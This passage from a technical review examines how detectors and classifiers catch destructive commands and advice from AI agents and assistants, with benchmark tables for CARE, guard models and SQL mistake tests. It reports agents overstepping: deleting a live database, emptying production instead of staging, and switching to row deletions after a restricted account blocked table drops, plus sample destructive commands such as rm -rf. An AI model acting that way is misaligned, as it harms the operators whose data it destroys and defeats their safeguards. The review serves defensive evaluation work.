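Bilal and colleagues propose an action envelope, the set of actions that an operational agent may take. Low-risk actions have well-tested ways to undo them. High-risk actions, such as changes to a database's structure or permanent configuration edits, change what counts as correct behaviour or have lasting side effects. Each organisation draws the line between low and high risk. There is also a cap on how much an action a may affect, written as |U_affected(a)| ≤ β_max.

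The table applies these definitions to the earlier examples. Notaro and colleagues list deleting a temporary log as low-risk. The other placements are inferences from each scheme's wording.

| Recommendation | Notaro and colleagues | GitLab | Bilal and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read one log file | SAFE | Read: allow | Read-only, so no change to assess |
| Delete one named, expired log file | SAFE | Delete: ask | Unclear: no way to undo it, but no lasting side effects |
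| Keep adding servers until latency falls | SAFE or RISKY | Write: ask | Low-risk steps, but the total needs a cap |
| Drop the old tables | RISKY or BLOCKED | Delete: ask | High-risk |
| Turn off the nightly backup | SAFE or RISKY | Write: ask | High-risk if permanent |

The definitions differ most clearly on the expired log file. Notaro and colleagues assess the whole command, including its target, so deleting a temporary log and deleting the system's programs get different labels. GitLab classifies the tool, so deleting a stale log and deleting the customer records fall into the same category. A tool that overwrites every customer's address would count as write, although it may destroy the old addresses as completely as a deletion would. If an administrator relaxes the rule for write tools but keeps it for delete tools, the overwriting tool falls under the relaxed rule.

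The label BLOCKED combines a prediction about the outcome with a decision about permission. The same command, "Drop the old tables", is RISKY if the tables might still be in use and BLOCKED if they certainly are. A scheme for classifying advice would do better to record the expected loss first, then apply a separate rule for who, if anyone, may accept that loss.

Turning off the backup changes little today, so an assessor could defend calling it SAFE. GitLab's default requires approval, but only because it requires approval for any edit. Under Bilal and colleagues' definitions, a permanent change is high-risk, while a pause until tomorrow with a tested way to resume might be low-risk. Their envelope is the only one of the three schemes that includes bounds, but it assumes that software enforces them, and a pasted command bypasses that software.

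All three schemes treat reading as safe, but it can be hard to tell whether an operation only reads data. Waghmare and Sufi warn that a database query beginning with SELECT, which normally just retrieves data, can call a function that changes it. In their review, an AI system suggested the read-only class for a browser search tool and missed an option that writes the results to a file.

### One recommendation in five versions

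Suppose the disk holding an online shop's PostgreSQL database is filling up, and an engineer asks an assistant what to do. The five invented answers below are ordered from one that sets no limits to one that sets nearly all of them.

| | Recommendation | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Clean up the database. | The engineer has to guess whether to delete rows, drop tables or do something else. |
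| 2 | Delete old records from the log tables. | "Old" has no date, and a table called refund_log may hold the only record of refunds. |
| 3 | Delete rows older than 90 days from web_sessions and page_views. | Nobody can get the rows back, and one very large deletion can fill the disk. |
| 4 | Copy both tables to the backup server and check that the copy restores. Count the rows older than 90 days, then delete them. | The engineer does not know what count would be suspicious, and the deletion still runs all at once. |
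| 5 | Do the copy and the count as in version 4. Stop if the count exceeds 2.5 million. Delete at most 10,000 rows at a time, and stop if free space falls below 20 GB. If the shop or a report fails, put the deleted rows back from the copy, which takes about 20 minutes. Keep the copy for 30 days. | The loss becomes permanent after 30 days, and the numbers may be wrong for this shop. |

Version 3 can use up the space it was supposed to free if it deletes hundreds of millions of rows. Each deletion adds to the write-ahead log, and the deleted rows still occupy space in the table until a later clean-up. The command looks precise, and many engineers would run it.

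The count in version 4 is a dry run, which shows what an action would affect without carrying it out. It becomes useful in version 5, where the engineer has a number to compare it with. If the condition selects 40 million rows when the assistant predicted two million, either the condition or the assistant's assumptions about the database are wrong.

Version 3 names its targets but is destructive. Version 5 is bounded and, for 30 days, not destructive, provided the shop can wait 20 minutes. Its last step puts back only the deleted rows, because restoring the whole tables would erase the rows that visitors will have added in the meantime. Waghmare and Sufi found this problem in SQLite, where dropping a table that an agent had created returned the database to its original state and erased a row that someone else had since added.

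The *ADMITBench* framework turns each recommendation into a record with fields for the action's parameters, the evidence, the checks performed, the authority required, and how to reverse the action and recover from it. An assistant that has to fill in such a record cannot stop at version 1. Duration and a stopping condition have no fields of their own, so they would have to go among the parameters. A record that fails one of the framework's hard requirements gets no overall score, so good marks elsewhere cannot make up for a missing safeguard. A completed field can still be false, just as a developer's hint can be; for example, an assistant that has not measured the shop's tables may invent the 2.5 million.

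A limit can also be present in the text but not work. In the same allowlist, Andrikopoulos found the entry 192.168.1.0/ where he needed 192.168.1.0/24. The number after the slash is a mask, which sets how many of an address's 32 bits must match. A mask of n admits 2^(32−n) addresses, so /24 admits 256. With nothing after the slash, the software read the mask as /0, which requires no bits to match. The entry therefore admitted all 4,294,967,296 addresses, turning the allowlist into what Andrikopoulos called an "allow-everything list".

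The engineer caught that error in his configuration file before it did any harm, but an assistant could just as easily put it in a command for someone to paste. Notaro and colleagues give a similar example, in which the command echo prints the words "kill 7890" if they are in single quotation marks but stops process 7890 if they are in backticks. A reader who checks only whether a limit is present will miss both mistakes. Andrikopoulos recommends checking how the software interpreted the configuration against what the engineer intended. For a mask, that can be as simple as displaying the number of addresses it admits.

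### Omissions, sequences and necessary destruction

Advice can be harmful even if it recommends no obviously dangerous step. An assistant may explain how to upgrade a database without mentioning a backup, or blame a temperature alarm on a faulty sensor and suggest waiting until morning when a cooling pump is actually failing. Waiting counts as an action here, so the advice to wait is destructive if following it as written ruins the pump. None of the three schemes covers waiting, because the engineer enters no command and uses no tool.

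Every answer leaves something out, so it is hard to decide which omissions count. A workable rule is to count a missing step if its absence makes the loss likely and either the site's procedure requires it or a competent engineer would expect it. Applying this rule requires someone to know the procedure. A detector that only looks for dangerous words cannot detect a missing step.

A sequence of recommendations can be destructive even if each one is safe on its own. Suppose a server keeps identical copies of its data on two disks. "Wipe disk A and let the server rebuild it from disk B" is routine advice, and so is the same advice with the disks reversed. If two engineers each follow one of these answers, and the second wipes disk B before disk A has been rebuilt, no complete copy remains. A detector that judges one answer at a time will pass both.

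*Beyond Attack-Success Rate* reserves its highest level for chains of agent actions in which each completed action is more severe than the one before, such as stealing data and then deleting it. The two disk wipes would not qualify because they are equally severe when judged separately. Waghmare and Sufi tested a guard that follows an agent's whole session. Once the agent has read data, the guard treats any later step that could send data out as irreversible unless the destination is on an approved list. In recordings of attacked agents, the guard stopped for approval at the harmful action in all 29 cases they could trace, compared with 18 for a rule that required approval before every write. All 11 extra cases depended on treating a visit to a web page as a possible leak. The guard covers only reading followed by sending, so it would not detect the disk problem.

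Bilal and colleagues' requirement for network changes transfers better. They ask that the safety conditions hold at every moment of a change, not only at the end:

I(x_t) = 1 for all t from 0 to T,

where x_t is the state at time t, T is the end of the change and I equals 1 when every condition holds. For the disks, the condition would be "at least one complete copy exists". The second wipe breaks it, whoever recommended it and however harmless it looks alone. Someone has to write the condition down first, though, and the check needs to know how far the rebuild has got.

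Sometimes the destructive step is the correct one. Once an attacker has controlled a server, wiping it and reinstalling from a clean copy may be the only way to be sure that nothing of the attack remains. Deleting personal data at a customer's request is also meant to be irreversible, because a company that can still restore the data has not done what the customer asked. Notaro and colleagues recognise this problem for commands, noting that blocking every unfamiliar command may hinder important work during an incident, while allowing them all lets dangerous ones through. Their definition of BLOCKED refers to the system's correct state. A compromised server is not in a correct state, so a strict reading of the definition doesn't forbid wiping it, but a program that reads only the command cannot tell whether the server is compromised.

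Destructive advice needs bounds even when it is correct. An AI adviser that recommends wiping an infected machine should name the machine and, if investigators will need the evidence, tell the engineer to disconnect it and copy its disk first. The adviser should also confirm that the clean copy used to restore the machine predates the attack, because otherwise the engineer may reinstall the attacker's software.

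## How do detectors recognise dangerous commands in an answer?

Advice that contains a literal command is the easiest kind to check, because a detector can analyse the exact text the engineer will paste. No published test seems to have used commands that an AI recommended to a person. The evidence comes from commands that operators typed into production systems or that AI agents issued. A command does the same thing whoever enters it, so these results should largely apply to advice too, if a program can first extract the command from the answer.

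### Finding the command

An assistant's answer usually mixes explanation, commands, configuration and sample output. Chat assistants tend to put commands in code blocks, which the window displays in a different typeface, so an extractor can start there. It has to work out which language each block is in, remove comments and prompt signs, and join commands that run over several lines. It also has to look outside the blocks. In the pg_xlog case, the assistant might write "free the space by running `rm -rf pg_xlog/*`" in the middle of a paragraph. (The program `rm` deletes files, and `-rf` makes it delete whole directories without asking.)

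A detector can misjudge a command if it doesn't see the surrounding text. "Never run `rm -rf pg_xlog/*`" is a correct warning, but a detector that receives only the command will flag it. If one line of an answer changes to the database's directory and the next is `rm -rf *`, the second line alone does not show what it would delete. `DROP TABLE <old_table>` has no target until the engineer replaces the placeholder, so a cautious detector would label it doubtful.

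Notaro and colleagues, the Huawei and Munich researchers who labelled commands SAFE, RISKY or BLOCKED, suggest using their language model to extract commands from tutorials, notebooks and operating procedures. An organisation could then search its runbooks for commands that break its security standards before an AI adviser repeats them. The researchers report no results for this use. Even on a command line, their interception software sometimes mistook screen output and password prompts for commands, and they had to remove them. An extractor has more chances to make that mistake when the answer is in ordinary language.

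### Why a list of forbidden words fails

The simplest detector searches the command for words such as `rm`, `kill` or `DROP`. It cannot distinguish the two `echo` commands that differ only in their quotation marks. It flags both the command that prints the word "kill" and the one that stops the process if "kill" is on its list, and passes both if it is not.

Another pair from Notaro and colleagues uses the pipe sign, which feeds one program's output into the next:

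- `cat $DELETE_LIST | grep *.log` is low-risk. It reads a list of files and prints some of the lines.
- `cat $DELETE_LIST | xargs -0 rm` is high-risk. It reads the same list and hands the names to `rm`, which deletes the files.

In a shell pipeline, the danger can depend on what comes after the pipe. A search for "delete" would flag a harmless command that has the word in a variable name. Checking only the first word of a command also fails. The program `time` runs another program and measures how long it takes, so `time ls` only times a directory listing, while `time kill -9 12345` stops a process.

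Word lists work better when the software should never change anything. *AgentNLQ* (2026) describes a system that turns questions into SQL database queries and refuses nine types of statement, including insert, update, delete and drop. Its users only want answers, so the ban doesn't block anything they need. An operations adviser has to recommend changes, so its rules must separate good changes from bad ones.

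*Soteria* (2026), a system that checks an agent's plans against formal rules, includes examples of such rules for databases. One requires every deletion to contain a condition that selects the rows:

Contains(query, "DELETE") ⟹ Contains(query, "WHERE").

The rule catches the common mistake of forgetting the condition, which deletes every row. But it allows `DELETE FROM orders WHERE id > 0`, which would also empty most tables. The matching rule for updates would reject `SELECT LAST_UPDATE FROM orders`, which only reads a column whose name contains "UPDATE". A formal proof that a plan obeys these rules would not correct either error.

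Names and descriptions are also poor evidence of what a software tool can do. *When Neither Side Confirms* (2026) used a rule-based program to search for destructive tools among those that developers offer to AI agents. The program checked verbs, descriptions, labels and confirmation steps. In 40 sampled code repositories, it missed 83% of the destructive tools. The study examined tools rather than individual commands, and it counted sending messages and moving money as destructive, actions that a word list built around deletion would not cover.

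### The bastion host and the Huawei classifier

Large cloud operators often require engineers to connect to production servers through a bastion host, a gateway that intercepts each command, assesses its risk and either forwards it to the server or returns an error. A command that an engineer pastes from an AI assistant goes through the same gateway. This is one of the few controls that such a command cannot bypass, as long as the engineer has no other route to the server.

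The gateway commonly relies on a list of rules that experts write and revise. Notaro and colleagues describe four weaknesses of these lists. Operators combine programs and options in ways that no rule anticipated. Experts may misjudge the risk. The gateway needs a default for commands that match no rule, and either default causes trouble during an incident. Command syntax is so flexible that the rules become almost as complicated as the commands themselves. Experts therefore have to keep checking the gateway's decisions. Because nearly all commands are harmless, this work is tedious and experts easily overlook something.

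In December 2024 the researchers proposed a classifier that learns from examples. It uses a small version of BERT, an older kind of language model that suits classifying text better than writing it. In the first of two training stages, the model learned the language of commands from 71,164 public Bash scripts on GitHub. (Bash is a shell, a program that reads and runs typed commands, and it is common on Linux servers.) The researchers hid 15% of the text fragments and trained the model to fill them in, and to judge whether one command really followed another in a script. This stage needed no risk labels and took ten days on a single graphics processor.

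In the second stage, the model trained on the labelled Huawei commands to learn to assign risk levels. The labels came from an existing rule-based system, and experts checked and corrected them. Of the 47,158 commands, about 80% were SAFE, 20% RISKY and 0.3% BLOCKED. The researchers kept a tenth of the commands for the final test.

The table gives the test results for the rare BLOCKED commands and for all dangerous commands together. F1 combines precision P and recall R as 2PR/(P + R), which is low if either is low.

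| Model | BLOCKED: precision | BLOCKED: recall | BLOCKED: F1 | All dangerous: precision | All dangerous: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word2Vec with random forest | 100% | 28.6% | 44.4% | 94.4% | 66.4% |
| 3-gram (short character sequences) | 85.7% | 75.0% | 80.0% | 93.3% | 85.8% |
| Bag of words | 32.1% (probably a misprint) | 37.5% | 50.0% | 70.5% | 32.3% |
| 4-layer convolutional network | 100% | 62.5% | 76.9% | 94.2% | 88.9% |
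| 9-layer convolutional network | 30.8% | 50.0% | 38.1% | 94.3% | 82.9% |
| LSTM network | none flagged correctly | 0% | none | 95.1% | 78.7% |
| Ensemble of 3-gram and 4-layer network | 83.3% | 62.5% | 71.4% | 96.0% | 90.2% |
| Notaro and colleagues' BERT model | 100% | 87.5% | 93.3% | 97.2% | 91.6% |

The BERT model did best overall, but the BLOCKED columns are based on very few commands. Nearly all the recalls there are multiples of one eighth, which suggests that the test contained only about eight BLOCKED commands and that the BERT model found seven of them. If so, its true recall could plausibly be anywhere between about 53% and 98%. Notaro and colleagues report a gain of 25 percentage points over the second-best model, but that is the BERT model's lead over the ensemble. The simple 3-gram model reached 75%, so the lead over it is 12.5 points, or apparently one command.

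The figures for all dangerous commands are more reliable because the test included more than 900 of them. The BERT model scored 1.4 points higher than the ensemble on these commands. Notaro and colleagues estimate that, with three million commands a month, a fifth of them dangerous, the BERT model would catch about 60,000 more dangerous commands than the ensemble. By their own figures, the increase would be about 8,400 (1.4% of 600,000).

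The researchers also used the classifier to audit the rule list. They compared its results with those of the rules and showed experts only the commands on which the two differed. This revealed several risky commands that the rules had missed. An organisation that already has a bastion host could use a classifier this way with little risk, because the classifier would not block anything by itself.

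This classifier seems to have no direct successor. Research has largely moved from checking operators' commands to checking those of AI agents, and from models trained on labelled examples to systems that combine written rules with a language model.

### How CARE scores a command

*CARE* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that checks each shell command from an AI agent in seven steps before the command runs. The detector reads the command and looks up some facts about file paths, but it does not receive the user's request or the rest of the conversation.

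1. CARE normalises the command by rewriting it in a standard form, for example by removing an outer shell whose only job is to run the real command. People can disguise a command so that its text changes but its effect does not, and this step undoes some common disguises.
2. It parses the command into programs, options, files and the connections between them. Unusual structure earns a score between 0 and 1: 0.05 for an ordinary pipe, 1.00 for feeding text straight into a program that will execute it. If CARE cannot parse a command that contains a high-risk word, it refuses the command.
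3. It assigns a risk class, using a list of about 250 program names. Reading files scores 0, fetching data over a network 0.40, changing permissions 0.75 and destruction 1.00. Risky options can raise the score.
4. It checks paths. Reading a system directory such as `/etc` scores 0.10, and writing to it scores 0.70. Any access to stored passwords or keys scores 0.85. Files in the agent's own workspace score 0.
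5. It compares the command with 139 patterns. Of these, 92 come from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques, and 31 from GTFOBins, a catalogue of ordinary Unix programs that attackers can misuse. Liu and colleagues wrote the other 16. Each pattern has a confidence value, which CARE multiplies by 1.00, 0.85 or 0.60 according to its origin. The highest result counts.
6. It adds up the evidence:

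 score = 0.3 × class + 0.3 × path + 0.3 × pattern + 0.1 × structure.

A score below 0.15 means "allow", a score of 0.35 or more means "deny", and anything in between is doubtful.
7. It settles the doubtful commands. If a command has a strong catalogue match, belongs to a high-risk class or accesses a protected path, CARE denies it. Otherwise, CARE sends the command and the evidence to an LLM judge instructed to answer "dangerous" when unsure.

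One of the published examples is `rsync -avz ./build/ admin@gpu01:/data/`, which copies a finished build of a program to another machine. Its class is network transfer (0.40). It touches no protected path (0), one pattern for transfers between machines matches (0.75), and its structure is plain (0). The score is therefore

0.3 × 0.40 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.345.

This is just under the limit of 0.35, so CARE called the judge, which correctly returned "safe". If the pattern had scored 0.77 instead of 0.75, CARE would have refused a routine deployment without calling the judge. Liu and colleagues describe the score as a heuristic that people can audit, not a probability of harm.

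CARE would probably block the advice to delete pg_xlog, even with no information about what a write-ahead log is. In another published example, an `rm -rf` command received a class score of 0.95. Under the same formula, that score alone gives 0.285, which is doubtful, but CARE denies commands in the destructive class once the class score reaches 0.70. It would also block the deletion of an abandoned build folder if it put that command in the same class.

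CARE gives programs missing from the list a class score of 0.35. With no other evidence, the total is 0.3 × 0.35 = 0.105, which is below the first threshold of 0.15, so even a dangerous command passes. Threshold tests suggest that this explains most of CARE's misses. In these tests, run without the judge's corrections, Liu and colleagues lowered the first threshold to 0.10. Recall rose from 75.91% to 96.82%, but the false-positive rate rose from 1.82% to 23.10%. CARE therefore still has the problem of choosing a default rule, because it must either let unfamiliar programs through or stop nearly a quarter of harmless commands.

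### How CARE compares with other detectors

The main test had 549 commands, 220 dangerous and 329 harmless. The harmless ones came mostly from a public collection that pairs descriptions with Bash commands. The LLM judge was Qwen3-Coder, an open model with 30 billion parameters, which assessed every command by itself. CARE used the same model for its doubtful cases. The regex baseline was a list of 22 regular expressions, or character patterns.

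| Detector | Recall | False-positive rate | F1 | Mean time per command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22-rule regex list | 17.27% | 0.00% | 29.46% | 0.01 ms |
| LLM judge | 67.27% | 11.25% | 73.09% | 45.90 ms |
| Llama Guard 3 (Meta) | 39.55% | 1.22% | 55.95% | 50.23 ms |
| Granite Guardian (IBM) | 82.27% | 45.90% | 65.58% | 17.25 ms |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard (OpenAI) | 30.00% | 1.82% | 45.21% | 459.89 ms |
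| NeMo Guardrails, with Qwen3-Coder | 58.18% | 7.60% | 68.63% | 95.23 ms |
| CARE without its judge | 75.91% | 1.82% | 84.99% | 0.34 ms |
| CARE | 75.91% | 0.91% | 85.64% | 2.32 ms |

CARE missed 53 of the 220 dangerous commands and refused three of the 329 harmless ones. Granite Guardian found more dangerous commands but also refused nearly half of the harmless ones. In a separate test on 300 ordinary tasks, Granite Guardian refused 131 commands and CARE refused one.

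The guard models were at a disadvantage. Their developers trained them to recognise harmful content in conversations, and Liu and colleagues included them to see how well that ability transfers to shell commands. Liu and colleagues also tuned CARE's weights and thresholds on 1,313 other commands from the same collections, while the guard models had no such tuning. They did keep commands related to those 1,313 out of the test. A larger, more recent model might also judge commands better than Qwen3-Coder.

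CARE's judge reviewed only 23 of the 117 doubtful commands in this test; CARE settled the other 94 without it. The judge allowed three and refused 20. The three it allowed were all harmless `rsync` transfers, and they account for the whole drop in the false-positive rate from 1.82% to 0.91%. A difference of three commands could easily be due to chance.

Liu and colleagues then removed one part of CARE at a time, again without the judge. Recall fell from 75.91% to 42.27% without the risk classes, 52.73% without the path check, 60.91% without the patterns, and 73.18% without the analysis of structure. So the detector's recall depends most on information about what a program does and where it acts, which a plain word list does not record.

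Removing the 16 patterns that Liu and colleagues wrote themselves lowered recall by 6.8 points, almost as much as removing all 92 from MITRE ATT&CK, which lowered it by 7.7. An organisation that adds a few rules for its own systems might see a similar benefit. However, hand-written rules can look more effective than they are when the people who wrote them also chose some of the test commands, as Liu and colleagues did for 12 of the 220.

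### Results on unfamiliar commands

A detector may do well on the collections used to develop it and badly on others. Liu and colleagues therefore tested CARE on 69 GTFOBins entries for programs they had not used when writing rules, 123 fragments of published attack code from the Exploit-DB archive, and 250 disguised commands. They paired each set with an equal number of harmless commands. The recalls below follow from their published F1 scores and false-positive rates.

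| Detector | GTFOBins: recall | GTFOBins: false-positive rate | Exploit-DB: recall | Exploit-DB: false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22-rule regex list | 34.8% | 0.0% | 69.9% | 1.6% |
| LLM judge | 88.4% | 23.2% | 71.5% | 22.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 65.2% | 5.8% | 56.1% | 6.5% |
| Granite Guardian | 94.2% | 60.9% | 91.9% | 56.9% |
| NeMo Guardrails | 76.8% | 24.6% | 61.0% | 19.5% |
| CARE | 59.4% | 13.0% | 53.7% | 8.1% |

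CARE loses its lead here, and its false-positive rate is about ten times higher than in the main test, where it was below 1%. Llama Guard 3 found slightly more of the dangerous commands in both sets and wrongly flagged fewer harmless ones, but took about eight times as long. On the Exploit-DB fragments, the crude regex list did better than either, because attack code reuses a few stock phrases that keyword matching catches easily.

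The ranking of detectors therefore depends heavily on the collection used to test them. An organisation choosing a detector would learn more by testing the candidates on a few hundred of its own commands than from any of these tables.

A last test shows that letting a language model overrule the static rules can be dangerous. Qwen3-Coder wrote 600 commands in response to requests for attacks, and the researchers ran them in a sandbox, an isolated system where they could do no lasting harm. With no detector, 74.83% of the commands ran successfully. CARE's rules alone cut the share to 37.33%, but adding the judge raised it to 52.50%. The judge let through about 90 successful commands that the rules would have stopped. Liu and colleagues suspect that the judge was too lenient because the same model had written the commands. An AI adviser and its detector might also miss the same dangers if both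 use the same model.

### Honest mistakes in databases, clusters and cloud tools

CARE's main test provides little evidence about how well detectors catch an assistant's unintentional mistakes. Of the 220 dangerous commands, 137 came from Atomic Red Team, a library that imitates attackers, and 71 from a collection of attacks on coding agents. The largest group, 80 commands, contains attempts to get outside the permitted workspace. Only 26 commands belong to the destructive group, which is the closest to a destructive recommendation. CARE found 23 of those and the LLM judge found 22, so their recall was almost the same.

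The test also covers only Bash and the related shell sh, one command at a time. Engineers who run cloud services use many other languages and tools, such as Terraform, which creates and deletes cloud infrastructure, and kubectl, which controls Kubernetes, a system that runs programs across clusters of servers. If CARE's list of programs did not include Terraform, the command `terraform destroy` would score 0.105 and pass. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu, 2026) describes Alexey Grigorev's case, in which an agent ran this command and deleted the live database. CARE's tests include some kubectl commands, but these caused most of the changed verdicts when Liu and colleagues placed the same commands inside a different shell.

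Kaya and colleagues tested detectors on honest mistakes in SQL. They wrote 22 typical mistakes and ran them by script, with no AI model involved. They screened the commands with two lists of forbidden patterns before passing them to the databases. The simple list searched for keywords. The stronger list first standardised the text and then looked for a wider range of destructive forms, such as an update with no condition. For comparison, they gave the script a restricted account, which could edit rows but not drop or alter tables. The table shows how many damaging cases each measure prevented on PostgreSQL, MySQL and MariaDB, for six of the nine classes of mistake.

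| Mistake | Cases | Simple list | Stronger list | Restricted account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropping a table or other object | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Deleting many rows | 12 | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| Overwriting many rows | 6 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Changing a table's structure | 9 | 6 | 6 | 9 |
| Wiping everything | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Running a staging clean-up on production | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The lists caught every dropped table, because `DROP` is a distinctive word. They did much worse on mass deletions, which use the same words as routine ones. They also missed a change that narrows a column, such as shortening a text field, which can cut off stored data even though the command does not mention deletion. The perfect result on overwriting is weak evidence, because Kaya and colleagues wrote that rule and the mistakes it catches in the same week, and did not test the lists on anyone else's mistakes.

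Neither list stopped a clean-up command that was meant for the staging copy but ran on the production database. A rule based on wording could not have stopped it without forbidding the clean-up altogether, because the command was correct and only its destination was wrong. Kaya and colleagues saw the same confusion when AI agents used Valkey, a fast data store. Its `FLUSHDB` command names no target and empties whichever database the user is connected to. In 23 trials, agents emptied production when they meant to empty staging, partly because the researchers had put the production data in the database where every connection starts.

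Blocking one command can also lead to another. In the agent trials, the restricted account blocked commands that emptied or dropped a whole table. The agent then used an ordinary delete command to remove rows from the same table in 6 of 36 paired trials on PostgreSQL and 8 of 36 on MySQL. An engineer whose command fails may well ask the assistant for another way, and get one the detector does not recognise. A detector for advice should therefore take its recent refusals into account.

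Published work on clusters and deployment tools measures how agents behave, but not how well detectors catch their mistakes. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 69 kinds of routine task, such as deleting stale branches of code or restarting a service, with instructions of varying vagueness. Some tasks used simulated versions of kubectl and other cluster tools. Across five combinations of agent and model, the agent changed something it should have left alone or went further than necessary in 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs in which it acted. Vague targets were the main cause of actions on the wrong object. Since the benchmark records the commands and defines the correct target for each task, researchers could also use it to test a detector.

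Such a detector would need more than a list of approved patterns. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) describes a hypothetical case in which an agent has to free space on a backup disk. The agent finds a directory called `/backups/active/`, takes "active" to mean backups still in progress, and uses kubectl to delete the contents, which are the only copies from which the database could be restored. As with pg_xlog, a misleading name causes the mistake. The command is valid, matches the approved patterns and runs with the right permissions.

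A detector can compare a command with what the user asked for. Anthropic built a classifier of this kind for the automatic mode of its coding agent, Claude Code, to look for actions that exceed the user's intent. Anthropic's internal log includes incidents in which one agent deleted branches of code after misreading an instruction and another tried to change the structure of a production database. Actions that exceed the user's intent are closer to honest mistakes than the examples in attack collections are.

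Two sets of results for this classifier differ widely. gu-log (2026) summarises Anthropic's own evaluation, in which the full system wrongly stopped 0.4% of 10,000 real actions and missed 17% of 52 real cases where an agent had overstepped. The first stage alone missed fewer (6.6%) but wrongly stopped 8.5% of ordinary actions. The second stage, like CARE's judge, therefore reduced false alarms but also let more dangerous actions through.

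besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises an independent stress test with much worse figures. Of 142 actions that went beyond the agent's authority, the classifier missed 115, or 81.0%. It also stopped 22 of 111 permitted actions, or 19.8%. The researchers had deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets next to each other, so that the agent could easily pick the wrong one. Anthropic's 52 cases came from ordinary use, where overstepping may often be more obvious. The stress test is closer to the engineer who has two similar databases and an assistant that names the wrong one.

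Recall ignores how serious each miss is. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* describes a severity scale that could be used to account for this. Overwriting a scratch file scores 0, deleting rows from a production database scores 7, and irreversible harm to a whole company scores 10. A buyer could then ask the developer how many cases scoring 7 or above the detector missed.

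## How can a detector judge advice written in ordinary sentences?

A shell command has a fixed grammar, so a program can often work out its effect from the text. Ordinary sentences are harder to judge because an adviser can mention an action without recommending it. "Delete the volume" is advice, "never delete the volume" is a warning, and "the last engineer deleted the volume" reports a past event. "Free up the volume" contains no alarming word, but an engineer in a hurry may read it as an instruction to delete everything stored there. A detector therefore has to work out what action, if any, the adviser is recommending before it can judge the danger.

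Most of the evidence on how well detectors judge written advice comes from records of AI agents' actions or from chatbot conversations about subjects such as privacy and fraud. Very little of it concerns advice to operators.

### Recommending, warning, quoting and reporting

The words "delete the volume" can appear in an answer in four ways:

- A recommendation asks the reader to do it.
- A warning asks the reader not to do it.
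- A quotation repeats someone else's words, as in "the old runbook says 'delete the volume'".
- A report describes what someone did or what happened afterwards.

Software has long confused using harmful language with mentioning it. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (2024) found that language models used to detect hate speech and misinformation wrongly flagged posts that repeated a harmful claim to rebut it. The researchers then added an explanation to the prompt, including the point that mentioning harmful language does not make a text harmful. False alarms fell, and the models still caught nearly as many of the harmful posts.

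Newer models still confuse describing a view with endorsing it. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models could identify which rules of a written policy a chatbot had broken in 1,000 invented conversations. One rule forbade suggesting that an AI could earn co-authorship of a paper by writing much of the text. The chatbot had said that "some might argue" for giving the AI credit, and immediately added that most guidelines rule out AI co-authors. GPT-5.5 reported a violation, matching the words but missing that the chatbot was describing other people's view and rejecting it. Errors of this type made up 54% of the sampled GPT-5.5 mistakes on straightforward rules.

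A detector cannot tell from grammar alone whether a sentence recommends a destructive action. *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (Reynolds, 2026) discusses the instruction not to output a token "unless the administrator asks", which forbids or permits the act depending on the circumstances. Similarly, "do not delete the volume unless the disk is full" is a warning on most days, but during an outage caused by a full disk it gives the engineer permission to delete. "Have you tried deleting the volume?" is phrased as a question but works as advice.

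A warning can also do harm. If a pump is failing, "Don't shut the pump down before morning" tells the operator to keep it running. A detector that passes every warning would miss this, so a detector should record "leave the pump running" as the recommended action and check that action.

### From a sentence to a set of fields

Once a detector has found a recommendation, it can turn the sentence into a short record and apply rules to the record instead of the wording. The method has four steps.

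1. Split the answer into separate actions, and decide whether each sentence recommends, warns, quotes or reports. "Copy the table, then delete it" contains two actions and needs two records.
2. Fill in six fields for each recommended action: the action itself, its target, its scope (how much of the target it affects), its limit (a size, rate or duration), its condition (when to start or stop) and the way back.
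3. Apply the organisation's rules to the fields. A rule might forbid deleting any volume on the list of live databases.
4. If a field that the action needs is empty, label the recommendation doubtful and ask the assistant to complete it.

Suppose an assistant writes: "Once you have copied web_sessions to the backup server, delete its rows older than 90 days, 10,000 at a time. If the shop fails, put them back from the copy." The record for the deletion would contain:

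- Action: delete
- Target: the table web_sessions
- Scope: rows older than 90 days
- Limit: 10,000 rows at a time
- Condition: start after making the copy
- Way back: restore the rows from the copy

"Delete the old sessions" would leave most of these fields empty, which marks the advice as unbounded.

The required fields depend on the action. Deleting data requires a target, a scope and a way to undo the deletion, while switching off an alarm requires a target and an end time. If the organisation required all six fields for every action, the detector would label nearly everything doubtful. *ADMITBench* uses a similar record for industrial advice, but there the adviser fills it in.

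Extraction can go wrong in two main ways. First, a phrase can have several meanings. For example, "free up the volume" could mean deleting its files, moving them elsewhere, or detaching the volume so that another server can use it. In such cases, the detector should leave the action field empty rather than choose the most likely meaning. Second, the action and target can depend on earlier sentences, as in "Do the same on the other server."

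A detector can also mistake a vague phrase for a precise one. In another case from Zhang and colleagues, a rule forbade giving exact deletion deadlines for biometric data, and the chatbot had said to "delete it after the event, perhaps". GPT-5.5 treated this as an exact deadline, which caused a false alarm. In field extraction, the same mistake would cause a miss, because a detector that accepts "turn the alarm back on later" as an end time would pass advice that has no end time.

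A partial safeguard is to make the extractor copy the exact words that support each field. An ordinary program can then confirm that those words appear in the answer, which catches invented values. It can also reject words such as "later" and "old" where the field needs a number or a date.

### Eight invented sentences

In this illustrative example, an engineer tells an assistant that a disk is full and asks what to do. The disk holds the only copy of an online shop's live orders. Each of the eight sentences is a separate answer.

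The keyword rule flags any sentence that contains a form of "delete", "drop", "erase" or "wipe".

| Sentence | Dangerous to follow? | Keyword rule | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the volume. | Yes | Flags | Hit |
| Never delete the volume. | No | Flags | False alarm |
| The last engineer deleted the volume and lost a day of orders. | No | Flags | False alarm |
| The old runbook says "delete the volume", but that step is obsolete. | No | Flags | False alarm |
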